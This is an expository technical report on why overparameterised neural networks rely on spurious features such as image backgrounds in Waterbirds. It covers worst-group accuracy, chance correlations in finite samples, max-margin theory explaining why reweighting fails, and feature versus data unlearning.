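# Spurious features in overparameterised neural networks and how to unlearn them

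## Spurious features, overparameterised networks and unlearning

A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the correct answers in the training data but does not predict them reliably elsewhere. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses the standard example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a network can score well using only the colour of the ground, but it then fails on a cow in a desert.

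Networks also learn spurious features in messier settings. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a network trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. It had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient before taking the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position was a good guide to how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

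One response is to make the network stop using the feature. Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022) call this "unlearning" the feature in *Adversarial Unlearning* and propose a training method for it, Reducing Confidence along Adversarial Directions (RCAD). Readers need a few definitions to follow this and later work, and two central terms, "spurious" and "unlearning", each have more than one meaning in the literature.

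### Training, overparameterisation and entropy

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label $y$. A feature is any property of the input that the classifier can compute and use, such as the shape of a beak, the colour of the background, or the brightness of a single pixel. A core feature is one that predicts the label wherever the model will be used.

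The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss on the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The loss $\ell$ penalises bad predictions and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label. The formula contains no term for which features the model uses, so ERM favours background colour if using it lowers the average loss.

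A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit every training label, including wrong or random ones. Many different parameter settings then reach a training loss of nearly zero, so the training data cannot be used to choose between them. In an animal classifier, one setting might rely on the animal's shape and another on the ground beneath it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives an extreme example with two features, one relevant and one not. A model that relies on the relevant feature gets two training points wrong and every test point right. Choosing by training accuracy would instead select a model that relies on the irrelevant feature, which gets every training point right but every test point wrong because the correlation reverses in the test data.

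Predictive entropy measures how spread out a model's predicted probabilities are. For a model with parameters $w$, Setlur and colleagues define it as

$$H_w(x) = -\sum_{y} p_w(y \mid x)\,\log p_w(y \mid x)$$

If a network gives the labels waterbird and landbird probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy with natural logarithms is $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325$. At 0.99 and 0.01 it falls to about 0.056, and at 0.5 and 0.5 it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the maximum for two labels. Entropy depends only on how confident the model is, so it can be low even when the model is wrong. It is useful on inputs where confidence would be unjustified, such as a photograph of a lake with no bird in it. The entropy for that photograph should be near 0.693. If the network answers "waterbird" with probability 0.99, the lake must be enough to produce that answer.

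### Chance correlations and shortcuts

Setlur and colleagues use "spurious" mainly for image features that are pure noise. Such a feature has nothing to do with the label but can still line up with it in a particular set of photographs. For example, random sensor noise might make one pixel brighter in most of the waterbird pictures. This chance correlation exists only because the sample is finite. Bell and Wang give an example from outside image recognition, in which air quality seems to follow the phase of the moon in one sample, but the pattern disappears in a new sample.

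Most other papers on the subject use the term for a feature that matches the label because the dataset's makers or its source built the match in. This report calls such a feature a shortcut. The best-known test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, they deliberately placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

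The two problems respond differently to more data. If a hundred times as many training images were collected in the same way, the bright pixel would appear about equally often with both labels and its apparent predictive value would shrink towards zero, but water would still be behind 95% of the waterbirds. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this in an idealised setting with several data sources, linear relations and Gaussian noise. If the spurious relation is the same in every source, it can be impossible to identify the stable features "even with unlimited data". The analysis also predicts that a few very different sources can be more useful than many similar ones.

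A Waterbirds training set ten times the size, with the same mix of images, would still contain the shortcut, but it would also contain ten times as many waterbirds on land, and those extra counterexamples could well help a network learn what the birds look like. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that when the core feature only partly predicts the label, the most accurate classifier for the training distribution must also use the spurious feature. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, so an ideal classifier does not need the background. Yet *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) found, as Nagarajan and colleagues had, that networks trained by ERM rely on the shortcut even when the core feature fully predicts the label.

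Formal definitions tend to fit shortcuts better than chance correlations. Tanaka and colleagues split the input into a core part and a spurious part and require that

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment},$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". In words, the spurious part adds information about the label during training, over and above the core part, and adds none once the model is in use. Read strictly, this leaves out Waterbirds. If the bird already settles the label, the background adds nothing even in training. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) has a looser definition that lets it in: a feature is spurious if its distribution given the label changes between training and test. In Waterbirds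 it does, since water is behind 95% of waterbirds in the training set and half of them in the test set. For a chance correlation the source of the data need not change at all. The only mismatch is between the source and the particular sample someone drew from it.

In an older, statistical sense, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that it arises because the relationship is "coincidental or confounded". Bell and Wang point out that a confounded correlation can be dependable. The tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so brightness predicts the tides quite well without causing them. Of the 287 machine-learning papers Bell and Wang reviewed, only 12 used causation as the test for spuriousness, while 126 used whether the correlation holds on new data. The definition at the start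 of this section uses that second standard, under which a feature is spurious only relative to where the model will be used. Water behind a bird would be decent evidence of a waterbird in a survey of real wetlands, but it is spurious in Waterbirds because the dataset's makers decided that the background should not count.

### Worst-group accuracy

A network that relies on the background does badly on the birds whose background is wrong, but there are few of them and average accuracy hardly registers it. Sagawa and colleagues therefore divide the data into groups by label and spurious attribute together. Waterbirds has four: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

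$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \Pr\big(\hat y(x) = y \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

They ran the same comparison on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. For both datasets, they further trained ResNet50, a standard image network already trained on other pictures, by ERM until it fitted the new data.

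| Dataset | Average accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, training | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |

Average accuracy barely reflects the failure because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that set, so getting 40% of them wrong would lower the average by only about half a percentage point.

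The training column shows that the networks had fitted practically every image in their worst groups, but this did not carry over to new images of the same kind. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, informally call this "memorizing": the network fits an example through details peculiar to it, without changing its predictions on other examples. The network uses the background, a spurious feature, to fit the 95% and memorises the remaining 5%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) again found networks with poor test accuracy on minority groups, though they were often perfect on those groups in training.

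Extra data helps with a shortcut when it increases the proportion of training examples that break the correlation, rather than just adding more from the same source. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) varied the number of these examples in CelebA and two medical datasets, CheXpert and ADNI. Worst-group accuracy rose as the number grew.

The measure requires someone to identify and label the spurious attribute. In Waterbirds these labels are already available because the makers chose each background. They also balanced the backgrounds in the validation and test sets. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning a model would probably be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set, which is often the case in practice. The labels also contain errors, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning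 with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a "Corrected Waterbirds" as well as the original. These details can't explain a gap of 37 points between the average and the worst group, but they may explain a gap of one or two points between methods.

### Two meanings of unlearning

Setlur and colleagues say a network unlearns a feature when its predictions stop depending on that feature. Feature unlearning in this sense keeps all the training images in use.

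Most papers with "machine unlearning" in the title are about data unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples rather than of a spurious feature. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) describes the usual problem. Someone asks for certain training examples, the forget set, to be removed, perhaps under a privacy law such as the European Union's GDPR or because they are mislabelled. The aim is a model that behaves as if it had been trained only on the remaining examples, the retain set. Retraining from scratch on the retain set would achieve this exactly, and unlearning algorithms try to approximate that result with less computation.

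Data unlearning can succeed without achieving feature unlearning, and vice versa. Perfect data unlearning of 100 random images from a network trained on Waterbirds yields the network that training on the other 4,695 would have produced. The background matches the label about as often in those images as in the full set, so the network would still use it. Feature unlearning may stop the network from using the background but leave traces of every individual photograph in its parameters, which would not satisfy a privacy request. The two goals overlap more when a few bad examples create the unwanted correlation, because removing their influence may also remove the correlation.

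Unlearning training data and unlearning spurious features share a difficulty that comes from overparameterisation. Block and colleagues show that a model that already fits all its training data also has the lowest possible loss on the retain set, the data left after removing what should be forgotten. Minimising that loss therefore doesn't require the model to forget anything. The gradients of the loss, which tell a training algorithm how to change the parameters, also vanish, so methods that follow them do nothing except add random noise. Block and colleagues propose looking for the simplest model that fits the retain set. A network that has fitted Waterbirds through backgrounds and memorisation presents much the same problem for unlearning features. Its loss is near zero on every training image, so the gradients from those images barely change its parameters.

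Feature unlearning therefore needs a training signal from somewhere else, and it takes four steps. The first is to diagnose the reliance by finding out which feature the network is using and how heavily. The second is to obtain amplified samples, which are inputs altered or chosen so that the spurious feature outweighs the core feature, such as an image of a lake with hardly any bird in it. RCAD produces these samples automatically by moving a training image a long way along the adversarial direction, the direction in input space along which the loss rises fastest. The third step is the unlearning itself, in which RCAD trains the network to have high predictive entropy on those samples while still fitting the original ones. The last step is to check that the network has stopped using the feature, since a network can become less confident on one set of altered images and still rely on the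 background in ordinary ones.

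## How noise comes to match the labels in a finite sample

A pixel whose brightness is unrelated to the bird will still correlate slightly with the labels in any finite set of photographs. The strength of that correlation depends on the number of photographs. Some of these pixels will match the labels better than others by chance, so the strongest correlation also depends on the number of pixels.

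### The size of a chance correlation

Give waterbirds the label $y = +1$ and landbirds $y = -1$, in equal numbers, and let $z$ be a noise feature with mean 0 and variance 1 that is independent of the label. In a sample of $n$ photographs, the correlation between the two is very nearly

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i z_i .$$

Multiplying $z_i$ by $+1$ or $-1$ at most flips its sign, so each product also has mean 0 and variance 1. The average of $n$ such products has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. A typical chance correlation is therefore about 0.1 with 100 photographs, 0.022 with 2,000 and 0.0045 with 50,000.

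Now take $d$ independent noise features. For each one, $\sqrt{n}\,r$ behaves like a standard normal variable, and the probability that it exceeds $t$ in size falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$. The expected number of features above $t$ is then roughly $d\,e^{-t^2/2}$, which drops to one at $t = \sqrt{2\ln d}$. So the largest correlation is about

$$\max_j |r_j| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln d}{n}} .$$

A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values. If all of them were independent noise, the best match to the labels would be about 0.09 with 2,000 images and 0.018 with 50,000. CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled images, has 50,000 training images, and Setlur and colleagues also tested RCAD on a random 2,000 of them. The number of features matters much less than the number of images. With 2,000 images, doubling the number of pixel values to 6,144 raises the best match only from 0.090 to 0.093.

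Statisticians met this problem in genetics, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Fan, Han and Liu (2013), in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, simulated 60 observations of independent Gaussian variables and recorded the largest correlation between the first variable and any other. They repeated this 1,000 times with 800 variables and again with 6,400, and the largest correlation was higher with 6,400. The formula gives 0.47 and 0.54 for these sizes, both somewhat too high for so small a sample.

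Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, worked out the distribution of this maximum. Their "maximum spurious correlation" $\hat R_n(s,p)$ is the highest sample correlation that any linear combination of $s$ features, chosen from $p$, reaches with a response that is independent of all of them. For uncorrelated features, $n\hat R_n^2(s,p)$ has nearly the same distribution as the sum of the $s$ largest of $p$ squared standard normal variables. With $s = 1$ this becomes

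$$\Pr\big(n\hat R_n^2 - 2\ln p + \ln\ln p \le t\big) \to \exp\!\big(-e^{-t/2}/\sqrt{\pi}\big).$$

The theorem requires independent observations, $s\ln(pn)$ growing more slowly than $n^{1/7}$, and features and a response with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Pixel values and $\pm1$ labels meet the tail condition because they are bounded. For 3,072 features and 2,000 images, the largest correlation has a median of 0.082 under the limiting distribution and exceeds 0.097 in only one sample in twenty. The simpler formula slightly overestimates the largest correlation.

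A classifier that used only that one pixel, with its correlation of 0.08 or 0.09, would get about 53% of the training labels right and 50% of new ones. The ten best of the 3,072 noise pixels would together reach a correlation of roughly 0.23. With all 3,072, the classifier has more weights than training images, which is the simplest form of overparameterisation, and some linear combination of the pixels fits the 2,000 labels perfectly.

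Fan, Shao and Zhou give a real example with 47,292 gene measurements from each of 90 people. A standard selection method picked 25 of them to predict the activity of one gene, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. They argue that this should be compared with the best correlation that 25 irrelevant measurements out of 47,292 could achieve, rather than with zero. The best single irrelevant measurement would reach about 0.49 by the formula above, if the measurements were independent.

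### Many weak correlations add up

To see what this does to a classifier, Setlur and colleagues use a model with one core feature and $d$ noise features, the same one in which they prove their theorem about RCAD:

$$y = \pm 1 \text{ with equal probability}, \qquad x_1 \sim N(\beta y, \sigma_1^2), \qquad x_2 \sim N(0, I_d).$$

The core feature $x_1$ is centred on $+\beta$ for one class and $-\beta$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma_1$. The vector $x_2$ contains $d$ independent standard normal values with no information about the label. The ideal classifier uses only the sign of $x_1$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\sigma_1 = 0.1$, the class centres lie five standard deviations from zero, so this classifier almost never makes a mistake.

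A simple way to learn from $n$ examples is to average $y\,x$ over the sample and use the result as the weights:

$$\hat w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i, \qquad \hat y(x) = \operatorname{sign}(\hat w \cdot x).$$

The weight on the core feature is close to $\beta$. The weight on each noise feature is exactly the chance correlation $r$ from above, a random number of size about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The squares of the $d$ noise weights add up to about $d/n$.

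Now apply these weights to a new example. The classifier is right when $y\,(\hat w\cdot x)$ is positive. The core feature contributes $\beta^2$ to this score on average, with variance $\beta^2\sigma_1^2$. The noise features contribute nothing on average, but they add variance equal to the sum of their squared weights, $d/n$. The accuracy is therefore about

$$\text{test accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta^2}{\sqrt{\beta^2\sigma_1^2 + d/n}}\right),$$

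where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. With $\beta = 0.5$, $\sigma_1 = 0.1$, $d = 8$ and $n = 20$, the fraction is $0.25/\sqrt{0.0025 + 0.4} \approx 0.39$ and the accuracy is about 65%. With 2,000 examples the noise term shrinks to 0.004 and the accuracy rises above 99%. If $d$ then goes up to 800, $d/n$ is 0.4 again and the accuracy falls back to 65%. For a given core feature, only the ratio $d/n$ matters.

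The noise features have a large effect only in combination. With 800 noise features and 2,000 examples, the core feature has a weight of 0.5, while a typical noise feature has a weight of 0.022 and the largest has about 0.08. Together, the noise features add a random amount with standard deviation $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$ to the score, while the core feature moves it by only 0.25.

Setlur and colleagues ran ERM on this model with the same settings and 20 training examples. Its test accuracy stayed below about 70% for the first 100 iterations, and further training improved only the training accuracy. This agrees with the 65% above because ERM ends up close to plain averaging here. Their loss pushes the weights towards $y\,x$ for every example whose score is still below 2, and most examples never reach that score because the weight vector's length is limited to 1.

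### Why training accuracy hides the problem

The same calculation comes out differently for an example that was in the training set. Its own noise $x_{2,i}$ is one of the terms in the average, so its score contains the extra piece

$$\frac{1}{n}\, y_i^2\, \|x_{2,i}\|^2 \approx \frac{d}{n},$$

which is always positive. The noise of the other $n-1$ examples still adds variance of about $d/n$, as it does for a new example. So

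$$\text{training accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta^2 + d/n}{\sqrt{\beta^2\sigma_1^2 + d/n}}\right).$$

The table works out both formulas for $\beta = 0.5$ and $\sigma_1 = 0.1$.

| Noise features $d$ | Examples $n$ | $d/n$ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,000 | 0.004 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 3,072 | 50,000 | 0.061 | 89% | 84% |
| 8 | 20 | 0.4 | 85% | 65% |
| 800 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 85% | 65% |
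| 3,072 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 93% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 99.9% | 53% |

Training accuracy first falls as $d/n$ grows and then recovers, while test accuracy keeps falling. In the last row the classifier is nearly perfect on its training set and barely better than chance on new data. Training accuracy alone does not distinguish this row from the first. The weights contain a copy of each training example's noise, and the classifier classifies the example partly by matching its noise to that copy. This is close to memorisation, except that the copied noise also disturbs predictions on new examples.

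### Better classifiers and the same ratio

Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification*, show that averaging is the optimal classifier for Gaussian classes of equal size when the noise has the same variance in every direction. It also performs exactly like least squares with infinitely strong ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) compares error bounds for two classes whose noise has no dominant direction, and finds that averaging does better than both ridge regression at finite strength and classifiers that fit the training data exactly. In the model above, the variance is not equal in every direction, since $\sigma_1$ is 0.1 and the noise features have variance 1, so there is some room to improve on averaging.

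The obvious improvement is to discard the noise features. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, study a method closely related to averaging that also divides each feature by its estimated variance. For equal classes and unit variances, their bound reduces to the accuracy formula above with $\sigma_1 = 1$. They prove that using every feature can be as bad as random guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable, and recommend keeping only the features that pass a two-sample t-test. This would work in the toy model, because the core feature has a correlation of 0.98 with the label and every noise feature has a much weaker one. It is harder with photographs, because no column in the data records the shape of the beak. A network has to build that feature from pixels, each of which may be only weakly related to the label.

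Classifiers that fit every training label run into the same ratio. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, analyse the linear classifier that separates the training examples with the widest possible gap, which is also where gradient descent on the logistic loss ends up. For independent features of unit variance and class centres at $\pm\mu$, they bound its test error by

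$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{C'\,\|\mu\|^4}{\|\mu\|^2 + d/n}\right),$$

with $C'$ a constant. With $\|\mu\| = \beta$ and $\sigma_1 = 1$, the fraction is the square of the one inside $\Phi$, apart from the constant. The proof needs $d$ to be at least of order $n^2$ and $\|\mu\|$ not too small, so it covers much more extreme cases than 8 features and 20 examples. Matching lower bounds show that a sharper proof could improve only the constants.

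*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends this to a small neural network that learns its own filters. Each input has two patches, one containing a fixed signal $\pm\mu$ and the other Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_p^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, and a small fraction of the labels are wrong. Training drives the loss close to zero in every case. If $n\|\mu\|^4$ is well above $\sigma_p^4 d$, the test error is close to the unavoidable error from the wrong labels. If it is well below, the test error is at least 10 percentage points above that level. The proof writes each filter as the sum of its starting value, a multiple of the signal, and a multiple of the noise in each training example, so the copies of the noise are explicit in this network too.

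### Where the calculation stops

Neighbouring pixels in real images brighten and darken together, so an image has fewer independent noise features than pixel values. This makes little difference to the largest single correlation, which depends on $d$ only through its logarithm. A tenfold cut in the number of features would lower the 0.090 above to 0.076. In the simulations in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, making 500 of 1,000 features strongly correlated with one another changed the distribution of the maximum, but not by much.

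Accuracy is more sensitive because it depends directly on $d$. When the noise is correlated, Cao and colleagues find that the sum of the squared eigenvalues of its covariance matrix replaces $d$. The eigenvalues are the noise variances along the matrix's principal directions, so noise that varies mostly in a few directions reduces accuracy less than the pixel count suggests. If the $k$-th eigenvalue is $k^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between ½ and 1, and the sample size stays fixed, the signal needed for good accuracy stops growing with $d$.

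A spurious feature may also depend on the core feature, a case the model excludes. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) allows for this dependence in linear regression and proves that the ridge penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. By contrast, a stronger penalty always lowers the error bound in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* when the noise is independent of the core feature and no direction dominates the noise.

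Shuffling the samples in a real dataset shows how much correlation arises by chance, without assuming independence or Gaussian values. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* applies this method to gene measurements from 148 prostate cancer samples. Shuffling breaks any real link between the predictors and a fitted model's residuals but keeps the predictors' relations to one another, so any remaining correlation between predictors and residuals is due to chance. The unshuffled data had more large correlations than the shuffled data, so some of them were not due to chance and would have remained with more samples from the same source.

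The hardest quantity to determine for a neural network is $d$. Setlur and colleagues suggest that linear models can be a rough proxy for how networks learn. They rely on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network as a linear model on a fixed set of features. But as *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) points out, a major advantage of networks over such kernel methods is that they learn features from the data. A network could build far more than 3,072 features from 3,072 pixel values, and the number it does build depends on training. The threshold still holds for the network that Kou and colleagues study, which does learn its filters, but the signal in their data is the same vector in every example, up to sign, whereas the pixels that show a waterbird differ from one photograph to the next.

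## Why overparameterised networks use spurious features

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues proposed an explanation for why an overparameterised network trained on Waterbirds tends to use the background rather than the bird. Whichever feature the network uses, some training images will not fit it, and the network has to memorise them. Memorising an image takes larger weights, and training tends to end at the solution with the smallest weights. The network therefore uses the feature that leaves the fewest images to memorise, which in Waterbirds is the background.

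### Model size and the worst group

The explanation came out of an experiment on model size. Instead of plain ERM, Sagawa and colleagues used a reweighted loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)),$$

where $\hat p_g$ is the share of training examples in group $g$. Every group then contributes equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land count for as much as all the waterbirds on water. On CelebA they trained ResNet10, a small image network, at widths from 1 to 96 (the width scales the number of channels in each layer). On Waterbirds they trained logistic regression on between 1 and 10,000 random features, which they computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained network.

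| Dataset | Model | Worst-group error, training | Worst-group error, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Wide networks | 0% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Overparameterised models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

On both datasets, average test error fell as the models grew, so anyone choosing a model by average accuracy would have picked one with high error on the worst group.

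In the same experiment with ERM, the worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Small models trained with ERM already relied on the shortcut, so the extra parameters cancelled the benefit of reweighting rather than creating the problem.

### Why reweighting stops working

Take a linear classifier with weights $w$, and call $m_i = y_i(w\cdot x_i)$ the margin on example $i$. The logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m_i})$, which is close to $e^{-m_i}$ when the margin is large. If some $w$ classifies every training example correctly, doubling its length doubles every margin and lowers the loss. Training can therefore lengthen $w$ forever, and only its direction settles. As $w$ grows, the example with the smallest margin dominates the loss, so the direction converges to the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible:

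$$\hat w_{\text{mm}} = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\ \min_i\ y_i(w\cdot x_i).$$

This is the max-margin classifier, and group weights do not change it. A waterbird on land gets a weight of $4{,}795/56 \approx 86$. Since $86\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-4.45)}$, the weight has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.45. This matters when margins are around 5 but becomes negligible as they grow without limit. The reweighted loss and ERM therefore lead to the same classifier. The Waterbirds results are close to this prediction. The worst-group error of overparameterised models is 42.4% at best with reweighting and about 44% without it.

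A small model cannot fit every label, so its loss has a minimum at finite parameters $w$, and reweighting the training examples affects where that minimum lies. A strong penalty on large parameters has a similar effect. On CelebA, overparameterised networks trained with a penalty a thousand times the default no longer fit every training label, and reweighting again lowered their worst-group error. The same penalty did not help networks trained by ERM.

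The argument depends on the exponential tail of the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier demonstrations of the failure, "importance weighting" being another name for reweighting, all used losses with such tails. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, keep the exponential tail but change what happens inside it:

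$$\ell_g(m) = \omega_g \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-\Delta_g m + \iota_g}\right).$$

The factor $\omega_g$ and the term $\iota_g$ only shift the margin by a constant, which becomes negligible as training continues. The factor $\Delta_g$ multiplies the margin, so its effect persists. With enough features, the trained classifier gives each group margins proportional to $1/\Delta_g$. If $\Delta_g$ equals the group's share of the data, a 5% minority gets margins 19 times as large as the majority's. Behnia and colleagues prove that the worst-group error can then approach zero, no matter how small the minority is. The proof assumes that the core signal is strong enough and at least as strong as the shortcut, and that the number of features exceeds roughly $n^2\ln n$. The method requires a group label for every training example.

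### The cost of memorising an example

If reweighting has no effect, something else must decide which feature the classifier uses. Sagawa and colleagues work this out in a model where each example has one core value, one shortcut value and $N$ noise values:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim N(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim N(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim N\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right).$$

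The spurious attribute $a$ equals the label $y$ in the majority groups and $-y$ in the minority groups. The max-margin classifier points in the same direction as the smallest $w$ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

The noise part of this solution is a weighted sum of the training examples' noise vectors, $\sum_i \alpha_i x_{\text{noise},i}$. For large $N$ these vectors are nearly orthogonal, and each has a squared length of about $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. Formally, memorising an example means adding a multiple of its noise vector to $w$, which changes that example's score and hardly any other. Raising one example's margin by $c$ requires a coefficient of size $c/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, which adds $c^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to $\|w\|^2$.

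The noise features, which were the spurious features in the previous section, are used here to memorise examples. A new example's noise is nearly orthogonal to everything in $w$. If the classifier has memorised $M$ examples by raising each margin by $c$, this adds a disturbance with standard deviation $c\sqrt{M/N}$ to a new example's score. For 300 examples and $c = 2.6$, the standard deviation is 0.82 with 3,000 noise features and 0.026 with three million.

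Their Proposition 1 gives the cost of using the shortcut alone. The proof puts a weight of 1.3125 on it and assumes that the shortcut is so precise that every value lies within 0.2 of $a$. Every majority example then has a margin of at least $0.8 \times 1.3125 = 1.05$ and needs no memorising. A minority example can have a margin as low as $-1.2\times 1.3125 = -1.575$, so the proof raises each one by 2.61 to bring it above 1. In total,

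$$\|w_{\text{use-spu}}\|^2 \lesssim 1.7 + \frac{6.8\, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

which grows only with the number of minority examples $n_{\min}$.

Proposition 2 does the same for classifiers that ignore the shortcut. The core value has the wrong sign with probability $\Phi(-1/\sigma_{\text{core}})$, and no positive weight on it can correct that. A constant fraction of all $n$ examples therefore needs memorising, so

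$$\|w_{\text{use-core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

for some constant $\gamma_3 > 0$. When the minority is a small enough part of the data, using the shortcut gives the smaller norm.

Theorem 1 extends the comparison to classifiers that use both features. It requires a minority share of at most 1 in 2,001, at least 100 minority examples, $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \ge 1$, $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \le 1/(16\ln(100\,n_{\text{maj}}))$ and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$. Under these conditions, with enough noise features, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. With no noise features, the reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4 (for a minority share of exactly 1 in 2,001, $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 = 1$, $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 = 0$ and a very large sample). The proof first uses Proposition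 1's construction to limit the norm of the best solution, which can therefore memorise at most one majority example in 200. It then shows that a classifier that did well on the minority would have to memorise more than that.

These conditions are much more extreme than those in any of the standard datasets. At the largest minority share the theorem allows, a dataset with 100 minority examples would need at least 200,000 majority examples. The minority share in Waterbirds is about a hundred times that limit. The theorem proves that the mechanism exists, but it does not predict the error on Waterbirds.

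### Counting the examples in a simulation

Sagawa and colleagues built a less extreme simulated dataset to reproduce their results on photographs. It has 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. Each example has 100 core coordinates centred on $y$ with variance 100, and 100 shortcut coordinates centred on $a$ with variance 1. They trained logistic regression on random features of these inputs, again with reweighting. An underparameterised model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at around 55%.

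A rough count explains why the model uses the shortcut, which leaves it fewer examples to memorise. The average of the 100 shortcut coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.1 around $a$, so it practically always identifies the attribute, and a classifier that uses it has to memorise only the 300 minority examples. The average of the 100 core coordinates has variance $100/100 = 1$ around $y$, so it has the wrong sign with probability $\Phi(-1) \approx 15.9\%$, and a classifier that uses it has to memorise about 476 examples. The shortcut would leave fewer examples to memorise as long as the minority share stayed below 15.9%.

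This count is only a heuristic. It charges the same for every memorised example and ignores classifiers that use both features. A closer estimate charges each example by the amount its margin falls short, as in the explicit model above. With weight $v$ on the average core value and $u$ on the average shortcut value, the quantity to minimise is

$$u^2 + v^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\!\big(0,\ 1 - y_i(v\,\bar x_{\text{core},i} + u\,\bar x_{\text{spu},i})\big)^2 .$$

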